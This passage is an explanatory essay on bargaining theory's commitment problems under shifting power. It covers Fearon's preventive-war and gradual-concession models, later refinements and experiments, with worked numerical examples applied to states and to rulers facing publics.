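# Commitment problems when power shifts: why promises of future restraint fail, and why publics losing power seldom act in time

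## What bargaining theory says about power, costs and promises

In bargaining theory, a commitment problem arises when two parties would both prefer some deal to a conflict but fail to settle, because one of them will later have reason to break the deal and nothing will stop it. The problem is most severe when power is shifting. A party gaining power (the rising party) may promise restraint towards a party losing power (the declining party), but the declining party will later be too weak to enforce the promise. Political scientists developed the idea for states close to war. Economists then applied it to rulers facing revolt, and in recent years some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether it also describes ordinary people who may lose their work to machines.

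Researchers repeatedly ask why a rising party cannot make its promise of restraint believable and why, if it cannot, declining parties so seldom act while they still have the power to. Answering both questions requires a little theory about what each side could get by fighting.

### One bargain, with numbers

Suppose a ruler and a public are dividing 100 units of something both want, such as income or land. The ruler may be one person or a small elite, and the public is everyone else, assumed for now to act as a single side. If they fight, the conflict destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. The ruler wins with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth on average 0.6 × 80 = 48 units to the ruler and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to the public.

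Those two figures add up to 80, but there are 100 units to divide. The remaining 20 are the bargaining surplus, which fighting would destroy. Any split that gives the ruler between 48 and 68 units leaves both sides better off than fighting. More generally, if the ruler wins with probability p and conflict destroys a fraction d of the total, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the ruler and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the public, so the surplus is d. As long as d is above zero, some deal is better than fighting for both sides.

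The standard statement of this logic is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. In his example, two players are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both would do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Fearon argued that the costs of war are a loss whoever wins, so two sides that could foresee them would do better to agree beforehand on roughly what they expect the fighting to bring, and avoid the costs. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what prevents that agreement, contrary to a common view among scholars of war that no further explanation is needed once each side expects its gains to exceed its losses.

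His result depends on three assumptions: there is one true probability of winning, even if the parties' estimates differ; the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and they can divide the thing in dispute finely enough to reach a settlement inside the range. The third looks the weakest, since some things, such as a throne, cannot be shared, but Fearon thought that money, trades across issues or taking turns could in principle make most disputes divisible. Powell (2006) went further and argued that supposedly indivisible disputes are really commitment problems.

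Deals can also fail because the parties disagree about p. If the ruler puts its own chance at 0.6 and the public puts its own at 0.7, the ruler will accept nothing below 48 and the public nothing below 56. Together they demand at least 104 units, but there are only 100 to divide. Talking may not settle the disagreement, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and sometimes a reason to hide it. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Japan knew more than Russia did about how well the Japanese army would fight, but could not have proved this without giving away its plans.

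A commitment problem can arise without any such misunderstanding. Two sides that agree on every number above and know each other's motives perfectly can still end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

### Leverage, used and unused

Where states go to war, a public can hold a general strike, refuse to pay taxes, refuse to serve in the army or the police or, at the extreme, rise up. These actions hurt the ruler, but they also hurt the people who take part, who may lose wages, go to prison or suffer worse. The model fits such actions imperfectly, because a strike seldom ends with one side holding everything. More seriously, the model treats the public as a single actor, when it is made up of people who may each hope that somebody else will take the risk. Fearon treated states as single actors too, and he acknowledged that leaders who order a war may collect its benefits while soldiers and citizens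 bear its costs.

Leverage is the harm a side can do, or the cooperation it can withhold, if it gets no acceptable deal. It shapes the terms even when nobody uses it. Say the ruler holds 75 of the 100 units and the public holds 25. Fighting is worth 32 to the public, so the public would rather fight than accept this division. Fighting is worth only 48 to the ruler, so the ruler would rather give up 7 units and keep 68. The ruler therefore concedes, and there is no strike. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) shows that, in general, at most one side can prefer fighting to the existing division, and the other side can always concede enough to prevent a fight. Where they settle within the range of deals both would accept depends on how they bargain. A ruler that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps the full 68.

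Slantchev also concludes that even a side certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on its opponent. Changing the values in the example can separate the two parts of leverage, the chance of winning and the capacity to do damage.

| Ruler's chance of winning | Share that conflict destroys | Fighting is worth, to the ruler | Fighting is worth, to the public | Public's share in a peaceful deal |
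|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 48 | 32 | 32 to 52 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 72 | 8 | 8 to 28 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 80 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 1.0 | 2% | 98 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

A public with no chance of winning an uprising might still hold out for as much as 20 units if its resistance would wreck a fifth of the economy. Once its resistance would wreck only a fiftieth, it can hope for at most 2. Nobody needs to fight in any of the four rows, which makes leverage hard to observe. Decades without a general strike could mean that the public's wages and rights depend heavily on the strike it could call, or that it has lost the ability to call one.

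### Later benefits and credible promises

So far the parties have divided the 100 units once. Most real bargains concern benefits that arrive year after year, and people generally value a later benefit less than the same benefit today. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit received next year, and it lies between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.9, a stream of 100 units a year forever, starting this year, is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 units today, of which 900 come from future years. If δ = 0.5, the same stream is worth 200, and half of that is this year's 100 units. The more patient the parties are, the larger the share of a deal's value that depends on promises about future years.

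Discounting also affects how to count the costs of conflict. Some models, including Fearon's, subtract a one-off cost, c, while others let conflict destroy a fraction, d, of all future benefits. With δ = 0.9, a one-off cost of 20 units is 2% of the 1,000-unit total, whereas a permanent loss of 20% is 200 units. The choice of convention can therefore determine whether a conflict looks ruinous or minor.

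Patience also varies with who is deciding. In *Preventive War*, a commentary on how states respond to decline, Levy observes that elected leaders answer for a war they start now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, which would make them less patient. But he also cites evidence that people discount future gains more steeply than future losses, so a coming decline may matter more to them than a single δ would suggest.

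A promise about the future is credible if the other side can expect the promiser to keep it when the time comes. A third party that punishes cheating can make a promise credible. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can leave each other alone if there is an effective sheriff, but otherwise neither can trust the arrangement. States have no higher authority to enforce their promises to each other. A public does have courts, but the ruler often appoints the judges and commands the police.

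Repetition can sometimes do the sheriff's work. Suppose the ruler has promised to take only 60 units a year. In any year it could grab 90 before the public has time to react. The public would then fight, since 32 is better than the 10 left to it, and from the next year on the ruler could expect only 48 a year. Keeping the promise pays if

60/(1 − δ) ≥ 90 + 48δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ of about 0.71 or more. A reasonably patient ruler keeps its word.

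If the ruler's chance of winning rises to 0.9, as in the second row of the table, fighting is worth only 8 to the public. That is less than the 10 that the ruler's grab would leave it, so the public accepts the grab. The ruler can then take 90 every year, and no amount of patience will hold it to 60. Repetition enforced the promise only through the public's leverage, so it stops working when that leverage is gone. Fearon notes a second limit, which is that repetition cannot sustain cooperation where a single betrayal may permanently eliminate the victim, as it would with the gunslingers.

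The remaining reason to keep a promise is self-interest. A ruler that needs healthy recruits will probably honour a promise to build clinics, even if no one can enforce it. Such promises are believable, but they last only as long as the ruler's need.

### Acting before power is gone

A party that expects to be weaker later has a reason to use its power now. Action taken for that reason is preventive, whether it is a war, a strike or an uprising. Levy sums up the thinking as "better now than later" and distinguishes it from preemption, which is a response to an attack that seems imminent. A preemptor wants the advantage of moving first. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was preemptive in this sense, and its attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive. Workers preempt if they walk out tonight because they expect the police to arrest their leaders in the morning. They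 act preventively if they strike this year because new machinery will have made strikes harmless in ten years.

Preemption creates a separate commitment problem. In the running example, suppose the ruler's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.5 if the public does. A surprise attack is then worth 56 units to the ruler and 40 to the public, and each side will reject any deal that gives it less. The ruler's share must therefore fall between 56 and 60 units, where the range was previously 48 to 68. A somewhat larger first-strike advantage would leave no split that both sides would accept. Fearon doubted that this effect often causes wars by itself, and thought it more likely to aggravate other causes by leaving less room for a settlement. Preemption depends on an advantage from striking first, whereas preventive action requires only that the balance of power is expected to shift.

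A party whose power is about to shrink can also bargain instead of fighting. In preventive bargaining, it uses its present leverage to obtain terms meant to outlast that leverage. A union might give up a strike it could win this year in exchange for shares in the company. The aim is to lock in part of the future benefits so that the other side cannot easily take them back. A promise of higher wages in ten years does not achieve this if the employer can ignore it without consequence when the time comes.

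### Decline as a motive for war

Before 1995, most writers on shifting power focused on why the declining side would fight. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) summarizes the realist position as being that a declining dominant power should, out of prudence, attack a rising challenger. It also notes that power shifts had only sometimes led to war.

The most careful treatment of the preventive motive is an earlier paper, Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), which traces it to leaders' perception that their state is losing ground and their fear of what will follow. Levy expected the motive to grow with the speed of the decline, the size of the eventual inferiority, the likelihood of a later war, and the chance of winning now with acceptable losses. He meant relative decline, so a growing state can still have reason to strike if its rival is growing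 faster. He also preferred to speak of a preventive *motivation* that contributes to wars, rather than of preventive wars as a type, which seems right, since few wars have a single cause.

Levy recognized that states have other responses to decline. In his notes he discussed finding allies, which he thought unreliable over the long run, and rebuilding strength at home, for instance by reviving industry. Neither is a settlement with the rising state, but his description of the preventer leaves room for one. He wrote that the preventer "wants war" in the sense that it would demand enormous concessions to avoid it, which implies that large enough concessions would keep it at peace. The rising state has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak, and it expects to be richer in future and able to pay.

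Fearon asked of the whole literature on preventive war why the rising state does not make the concessions that would avert an attack. He credited Levy and Jack Snyder with raising the issue of credible commitment, but knew of only one scholar, Stephen Van Evera in a 1984 dissertation, who had analysed it at any length. Fearon's own answer was that the concessions would have to consist mostly of future restraint, which the rising state cannot guarantee.

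## Why a rising power cannot promise restraint (1995)

Fearon thought preventive motives were more common in history than preemptive ones, and he quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. To show why concessions might fail to avert such a war, he extended his model of a single bargain to an endless series of periods and let the odds of winning a war change after the first period.

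### The model step by step

Two parties divide a benefit worth 1 unit every year, forever. Each year the rising party demands a share, and the declining party either accepts or fights. A war costs each side c once, and the winner keeps the whole benefit from then on. The rising party would win a war with probability p1 this year, and its chance rises to p2 next year and stays there. Both parties know this, and both discount later years by δ.

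If δ = 0.9, c = 2, p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.7, the whole stream of benefits is worth 10 units today, and each side loses the equivalent of two full years of that stream by fighting a war.

By next year, power has shifted and the declining party's chance of winning has dropped to 0.3, so fighting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 unit to it. A share of 0.1 a year forever is also worth 1 unit, so the rising party can demand up to 0.9 a year and the declining party will accept. In general, the largest demand it will accept is p2 + c(1 − δ).

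The most the rising party can offer the declining party this year is the whole unit. The declining party would then have 1 unit now and 0.1 a year from next year on, worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units in total. If it fights now, while its chance of winning is still 0.7, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 units. So it attacks even when offered the whole unit.

In symbols, the declining party attacks if

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c].

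The left side is the value of fighting now. The square bracket is what the declining party will have from next year on, which equals the value of fighting then. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02.

The war destroys 4 of the 10 units. Any permanent division that gave the rising party between 0.1 and 0.5 a year would have been at least as good for both sides as fighting now. Most of the loss falls on the rising party, which expects only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 unit from the war but would have 5 if it could commit to taking 0.5 a year. It would willingly make that commitment if it could. But the declining party knows that next year the rising party will be able to take 0.9 and will do so.

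### Why the cost of war deters so little

The prospect of losing 2 units in a war, equal to two years of the entire benefit, does little to deter the declining party because it bears that loss whether or not it fights. If it fights now, it loses the 2 units immediately. If it waits, the rising party will push it down to what it could get by fighting next year, which is already reduced by 2 units. Waiting only postpones the loss by a year, which saves 0.2 units.

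The loss of power is much larger. Leaving the cost of war aside, fighting now brings the declining party 7 units on average. Waiting brings this year's 1 unit plus 0.9 × 3, or 3.7. Waiting therefore loses the declining party 3.3 units and saves it 0.2. Multiplied by (1 − δ), these are the 0.33 and 0.02 in the condition.

With the other numbers unchanged, the declining party would attack even over a far smaller shift, as long as p2 is above about 0.356, which is less than six percentage points higher than p1. Powell's *War as a commitment problem* later generalized the point to several kinds of large, rapid shifts in power.

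Fearon's condition understates the effect of extremely high costs. Read literally, it implies that the declining party in the example would attack even if war cost it 30 units, three times the value of everything in dispute. This cannot be right, because the rising party can never demand more than the whole benefit. Once the declining party's cost of war, c, passes 3, the rising party takes everything next year, so a higher cost makes attacking now less attractive without making next year's deal any worse. Attacking is no longer worthwhile once c reaches 6, which is still a very destructive war.

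The condition also depends on who makes the demands. Fearon lets the rising party make them every year, so it gets the whole bargaining surplus. If the two sides instead split next year's surplus equally, the declining party would get 0.3 a year rather than 0.1, and waiting would be worth 3.7 units, still less than the 5 units from fighting. Giving the rising party all the gains from peace means a smaller shift in power can cause war, but the shift in this example would cause war even with an equal split.

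In ordinary repeated dealings, patience helps people keep their promises, but here it makes war more likely. Suppose δ is 0.5 and war still costs a fifth of the whole stream, which is now 0.4 out of 2 units. Fighting now is worth 1.0 to the declining party and waiting is worth 1.1, so it accepts the offer. The rising party can offer only one good year, and the more the declining party cares about later years, the less that year is worth to it. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) describes some experimental support for this, an earlier laboratory study that found more preventive wars when the discount factor was larger.

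### What the declining party is afraid of

The two sides in this model agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars begin when states disagree about their relative power. Fearon replied that preventive war can happen partly because they agree. If the declining side did not foresee the shift, it would accept a reasonable offer now and learn only later that this was a mistake.

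In Fearon's model, a rising power's promise of restraint fails because the power will be in a stronger position next year, and assurances about its character do not change that. Neither side needs bad intentions. The rising power only has to prefer more to less, whereas in the usual accounts of mistrust between states, each side worries that the other may be or become greedy.

Even if the declining party does not expect an attack, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, as Fearon put it. He illustrated this with the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over a country that depended on it. He argued that one could predict higher oil prices without knowing anything about Saddam Hussein's future intentions.

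Fearon's longer example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. War would have remained costly, so Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would endanger the stability of the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russian leaders might have liked to promise not to push so hard, but Fearon thought such a deal so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one.

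Fearon concluded that preventive concerns made German leaders much more willing to risk the First World War, but that the war had other causes as well. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

The declining party also has a commitment problem. If it could commit today to fighting next year rather than accepting much worse terms, it might not need to fight this year. In the example, if it could commit to fighting next year unless it received 0.45 a year, the rising party would expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 units from that war and 5.5 from conceding, so it would concede. The declining party would then get all of this year's benefit and 0.45 a year afterwards, which is worth slightly more than the 5 units it can get by attacking now.

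But the threat is not believable. Next year, fighting will be worth only 1 unit to the declining party, so it will accept an offer of 0.2 a year, which is worth 2 units. A union may likewise vow to strike in ten years against any wage cut, but if strikes no longer hurt the employer by then, the union's members will probably prefer lower wages to a strike they expect to lose.

Even a binding vow would not always prevent war. If p2 were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the rising party would expect 7 units from a war next year and would refuse to leave the declining party more than 0.3 units a year. Waiting would then be worth at most 3.7 units to the declining party, so it would attack now.

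### Transferring power instead of promising restraint

In the original example, the rising party's best offer is 3.1 units too small. It will soon have enough to cover the difference, and would hand that over in advance if it could. But in Fearon's model it can offer only this year's benefit.

Fearon did name one remedy, which is for the rising party to hand over or limit the sources of its new power. If it gives up enough of them to keep its later chance of winning at about 0.355, the declining party has no reason to attack. The rising party then gets nothing this year and about 0.56 a year afterwards, for a total of 5 units, compared with 1 unit from war, so it gains by weakening itself. Fearon thought this might explain the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that had gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, and sometimes did.

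Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved a formal version of this suggestion in a two-period model. The parties bargain over territory and also over military resources, which affect who would win a war but bring no benefit in themselves. When both are negotiable, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the expected shift in power. A transfer of resources takes effect at once, unlike a promise, so the rising party will bargain from a weaker position in the second period whether it wants to or not.

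Chadefaux gives several historical cases. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, whose foreign minister, Kaunitz, declared it impossible to sit by while Russia destroyed the balance of power. The partition of Poland in 1772 gave Austria Polish territory to offset Russia's gains. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers when the United States was planning a navy "second to none", and it involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority to keep German growth from causing an uncontrollable shift in military power.

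These cases show that states bargain over power as well as over benefits, but not that war would have followed if the bargaining had failed. Chadefaux argues that the practice is more common than it looks, because states quietly refrain from arming or conquering when they expect a hostile reaction. The argument is plausible but hard to test.

A transfer may also do less than the model suggests. Destroying a warship removes power, but the rising state can still only promise not to build another. Chadefaux acknowledges that scrapping ships brings only temporary relief if that state's economy keeps growing, and he doubts that China, for instance, would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. When the same asset supplies both wealth and power, he finds that war can return if the rising party values the future less than the declining party does, because it will be unwilling to give up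 much today. Territory raises this problem because conceding it changes who would win the next dispute.

Some sources of power, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, cannot be given up in part. The state may therefore have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that the rival becomes the one that cannot promise restraint. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also weakens itself against the others. Leaders who make concessions may also face opposition at home. Many in the Japanese army and on the political right regarded Prime Minister Hamaguchi's signing of a naval agreement in 1930 as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even a leader who overcomes such opposition cannot guarantee what a successor will do.

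### Reputation, repeated dealing and outside enforcement

Fearon's model already includes repeated dealing, the most familiar reason people keep promises that nobody can force them to keep. The parties bargain every year forever, but after the shift the declining party prefers any share above 0.1 a year to a war, so it will no longer fight over a broken promise.

This conclusion would change if the declining party kept some other way to hurt its rival. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, have registered an experiment on one such way, economic sanctions. In their model, closer economic ties make both sides richer and speed up the shift in power, but also make the declining side's sanctions more painful. They expect war at medium levels of integration, where the shift is large and sanctions are weak, and peace at high levels, where the threat of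 severe sanctions restrains the rising side.

Reputation works through other people's reactions. A rising party that could take 0.9 a year will keep a promise to take 0.5 only if it would lose at least 0.4 a year by breaking it, through reduced trade, lost allies or trouble at home. Someone would have to impose those losses on a party that is becoming more powerful, for the sake of one that is becoming less useful as an ally. That may happen, but the declining party would be relying on third parties' future conduct as well as its rival's.

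Outside enforcement needs a guarantor that will stay stronger than the rising party and is willing to act. Weaker arrangements may still help. The coal and steel authority could fine members but could not physically enforce its rulings. Chadefaux thinks its monitoring would at least have given early warning of cheating, but a warning helps only a party that can still act on it.

Abbink and colleagues tested several of these mechanisms with students in Nanjing. In each game a rising and a declining player divided 10 tokens in the first stage and another 10 in the second. The declining player could reject either offer and fight for all 20 tokens, at a cost of 5 tokens to each player. In the baseline version, the declining player's chance of winning was 80% in the first stage and 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens on average, one more than the rising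 player could offer in that stage. The rising player could announce a plan for the second stage but did not have to follow it.

| Version of the game | Prediction if both players are self-interested | Games in which the declining player fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (first-stage chance of 70%) | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise about the second stage | Peace | 44.3% |
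| Same partner and roles for 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Two minutes of written chat before each game | War | 28.9% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

Changing the size of the shift, the cost of fighting or the rising player's ability to commit moved the results in the predicted direction, but they were nowhere near the all-or-nothing pattern the theory predicts. The stakes were small, and many declining players may have preferred a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average.

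Playing repeatedly with the same partner made war less frequent, but it did not make rising players more restrained. They offered close to the maximum in the first stage and close to nothing in the second, and declining players paid little attention to the plans rising players announced. The experiment also favored repetition, because the declining player was strong again at the start of every round and could punish a partner who had been stingy in the last one, which a party in lasting decline cannot do.

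The games with chat come closer to an exception, because some pairs apparently agreed on 5 tokens in each stage. That required the declining player to trust the rising player after the shift. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 31.2% of the time when they could chat, compared with 66.1% in the baseline. So some people will believe and keep a promise that nothing enforces, at least when only a few tokens are at stake.

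Binding promises reduced war by less than one might expect, largely because many rising players promised too little. In 42.2% of cases, the rising player's two offers totaled less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from fighting at once, and 59.8% of those cases ended in war. When the offers totaled 11 or more, 31.8% of cases ended in war. Rising players earned about the same as in the baseline, while declining players earned an average of 11.8 tokens, up from 10.2.

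## How power can be lost in small steps without a fight (1996)

In Fearon's 1995 model, power shifts once, by a large amount, for reasons unrelated to the bargain. But the thing two parties are dividing is often itself a source of power. A state that gains a province also gains its taxes and recruits, and a ruler who gains control of the courts will find the next dispute easier to win. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) found that such bargains usually do not end in war, even though each concession weakens the party that makes it and exposes it to further demands. The declining party may lose everything, a little at a time, without ever having a reason to fight.

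In the model, two states divide territory. Each year one of them, the rising party, imposes a new division, and the other, the declining party, accepts it or goes to war. Each side's odds of winning a war depend on last year's division, because the rising party has not yet had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. If the declining party accepts, the new division sets next year's odds. A "year" stands for however long it takes to turn gains into power.

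Fearon had states in mind, but he suggested that the model might also describe a dictator bargaining over state revenues or civil liberties with an opposition group that could start a civil war. He thought it might be realistic in that case to let the dictator make all the offers.

### The largest step that meets no resistance

Let x be the rising party's present share, y the share it demands this year, and p(x) its chance of winning a war if it holds x. As before, a war costs each side c once and the winner keeps everything. The rising party does best by choosing the y that makes the declining party indifferent between fighting and giving in:

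(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c].

As in the 1995 condition, the left side is the value of fighting now and the right side is the value of waiting. Here, however, next year's odds depend on the demand, y. Next year y becomes the present share, and the rising party repeats the calculation.

In the simplest case p(x) = x, so a party holding half the territory has an even chance of winning. The equation then reduces to

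y = x + c(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the rising party takes another 0.02 each year. A permanent loss of 0.02 a year is worth 0.2 units today, which is exactly what the declining party saves by putting off the cost of a war for a year. (The same quantity, c(1 − δ)², was the threshold in the 1995 condition.)

Suppose the rising party starts with half. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 units to the declining party. If the declining party accepts the first step instead, it keeps 0.48 units this year and can still fight next year, when fighting will be worth 2.8 units. That option is worth 0.48 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3 units, the same as fighting now.

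| Years elapsed | Rising party's share | Declining party's share | Fighting would then be worth, to the declining party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |

After 15 years the declining party's threat to fight is worth nothing, so the rising party takes the rest in one step. Under Fearon's formula, the rising party would instead keep taking 0.02 a year for another ten years, but only because the formula allows the declining party's expected future payoff to fall below zero. The declining party can always avoid a negative payoff by giving in.

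Discounted to the start, everything the declining party receives over the 15 years is worth 3 units, the same as it could have expected from fighting at the outset. The rising party gets the other 7, compared with 5 if it had left the original division alone and 3 if there had been a war.

### Who bears the loss

If the declining party is a public, the model suggests that it may never act because it never gains by fighting. The public in the example foresees the whole path and makes no mistake, but every year it receives exactly what a fight in that year would bring. This result requires a rising party that can control the pace of the shift, so it doesn't apply to a slow economic shift that nobody controls.

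Fearon compared this with a bargain over something that has no effect on power. The rising party would then take 0.2 at once and stop, leaving the public 0.3 a year forever, which is also worth 3 units. When what they bargain over does confer power, the public resists large demands more firmly, and the rising party needs ten years to take the same 0.2. The public is better off for the first nine years, but the rising party keeps demanding more after the public's share has fallen to 0.3.

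The two outcomes are worth the same only because later benefits are discounted. Half of all benefits from year 16 onwards would be worth 5 units to the people alive in year 16, but only about 1 unit at the start. The model treats the public as a single actor that lives forever and accepts this trade for itself. In a real public, the people who accept the early steps keep nearly half, while the people alive at the end bear the loss and by then have no threat worth making.

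A more patient public loses ground more slowly but still ends with nothing. If δ is 0.95, each step is only 0.005 and the public's threat lasts for 80 years.

The public gradually loses its share in this example because the rising party can change the division on its own. Neither side would ever start a war to change the existing division, since at the outset keeping half forever is worth 5 units to each of them and a war is worth 3. The rising party never has to threaten war. It takes a little more and leaves the public to decide whether to fight over it. Fearon acknowledged that other ways of bargaining could give very different results, and he conjectured that the division would stay where it was if every change needed both sides' agreement. So a public with an effective veto could keep its half without being any more likely to win a fight. The veto would need protection too, since a ruler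 might weaken it in small steps.

### Salami tactics

Politicians used this method long before anyone modelled it. In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". His version depended on the opposition being a group rather than a single actor. Each slice removed particular people, and those who remained may have felt they had lost little.

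In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling used a child who has been told not to go in the water to illustrate salami tactics, which means gaining ground in steps too small to provoke a response. The child dangles its feet in the water, then stands up in it, then wades about, and is soon swimming out of sight. Schelling argued that this works because most commitments are unclear about minor violations. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border, so an intruder can begin with something equally minor, call it an accident if anyone objects, and treat silence as a precedent.

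In Fearon's model, the declining party sees every step and knows where the steps lead, but still gives in. Schelling suggested that a country might deter small intrusions through a reputation for occasionally overreacting. That could work against an intruder who is unsure where the limit lies. It is harder to see how it would work in Fearon's model, where both sides know that the declining party is better off giving up a small slice than fighting over it.

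*Salami Tactics* (2021) models how a state can expand while avoiding major war when its rival is uncertain about its aims. The expanding state has a reason to present each step as limited and legitimate, because a rival that fears further expansion is more likely to retaliate. The study also cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by taking it than by coercive threats. This finding supports Fearon's account, in which one side acts and the other decides whether to respond, but it does not show how often such gains add up to the loss of everything.

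Concessions may also end in a major war. Powell's *War as a commitment problem* describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s, unsure how much would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government grew more confident that it was facing someone it would rather fight than satisfy. Hitler still told his commanders that August that the West would probably not intervene. His demands were much larger than the steps in Fearon's model, and he misjudged what Britain would accept.

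### Where the slide stops

In the worked example, a public that loses a hundredth of the benefits also loses one percentage point of its chance of winning. Fearon also considered weaker and stronger links between benefits and the chance of winning, using p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, kept between 0 and 1. The example uses b = 1. With δ, c and the equal starting shares unchanged, his equations give the following results.

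| Chance of winning lost with each hundredth of the benefits | First year's step | What the public is left with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points (b = 0.2) | 0.071 | 0.25 a year, indefinitely |
| 1 percentage point (b = 1) | 0.020 | Nothing after 15 years |
| 2 percentage points (b = 2) | 0.011 | Nothing after 11 years |

In all three cases, what the public receives is worth 3 units at the start. The smallest first step leads to the earliest total loss, because a public that stands to lose a lot of power will refuse to give up more than a little at a time. A small first demand is therefore not evidence that whoever makes it aims to take only a little.

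When b is below 1, which Fearon called "defense dominance", the public loses benefits faster than it loses the ability to fight for them. Eventually it would rather fight than give up any more, and the division settles there. When b is above 1 ("offense dominance"), the result depends on the starting division. In the last row, if the party making the demands had started with 0.28, it would have had to make concessions itself, year after year, until it held only 0.2, which the other side would not think worth a war.

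The row that applies to a public depends on what the public is giving up. A wage cut may leave workers nearly as able to strike as before. Restrictions on unions may cost workers little money at first but greatly reduce their ability to resist the next demand. If so, a public that guards its income and neglects its sources of leverage has its priorities backwards.

### Concessions that cause a jump

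The rising party can keep its demands too small to be worth fighting over only if the benefits can be divided finely enough. Suppose the benefits in the main example can change hands only in pieces of 0.05. The public will refuse to give up even one piece, because the rising party could then push the public's share down to 0.25 within about two years. That path is worth about 2.7 units to the public, less than the 3 it expects from fighting. The rising party would rather keep its half than fight, so the division does not change. Fearon thought bargaining over electoral systems might face this problem, since there may be only a few workable systems.

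War becomes possible when one side would rather fight than accept the current division of benefits and any concession would cause a jump in power. Suppose two states each hold half of some territory, but the rising party would win a war with probability 0.7. War destroys a fifth of all benefits from then on, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year to the rising party, and it will not settle for the half it holds. Any land the declining party could give up includes a mountain pass that would raise the rising party's chance of winning to 0.8.

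With δ = 0.9, fighting now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 units to the declining party. If it gives up the pass and almost nothing else, it keeps about 0.5 this year, but the rising party can then push it down to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a year. Conceding is therefore worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.94 units, so the declining party fights. Both sides would have preferred to fighting any permanent division that gave the rising party between 0.56 and 0.76, but the rising party cannot promise to leave the pass unused. Fearon gave the Golan Heights as an example of territory that a state might fight over for this reason.

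In Fearon's version, war causes only a one-time loss, which matters little to very patient parties, so any jump can make them fight. Powell objected that this result is not robust. He found that if war permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee war between very patient parties. That is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, but only about 2 if it destroys a fiftieth.

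Powell's appendix shows that this larger threshold applies when the party losing power makes the offers. In the mountain pass example, that party could give up the pass and then offer its rival 0.64 a year, which is what the rival could get by fighting at the new odds. It would keep 0.36 a year, much better than a war. Because it makes the offers, it keeps what the two sides save by avoiding war, which partly makes up for its loss of power. If the rising party makes the demands, it takes those savings itself, and even a small jump can cause war between patient parties, however destructive the war. A public losing power to a ruler who sets the terms is in this weaker position.

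A jump in power does not cause war if both sides would rather keep the existing division than fight. The declining party then refuses the concession that would cause the jump, and the rising party does not fight for it. A ruler might therefore do better to first take things that the public can lose gradually, and leave control of the army or the right to vote until last.

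## Why rulers' promises to a rebellious public expire (2000–2001)

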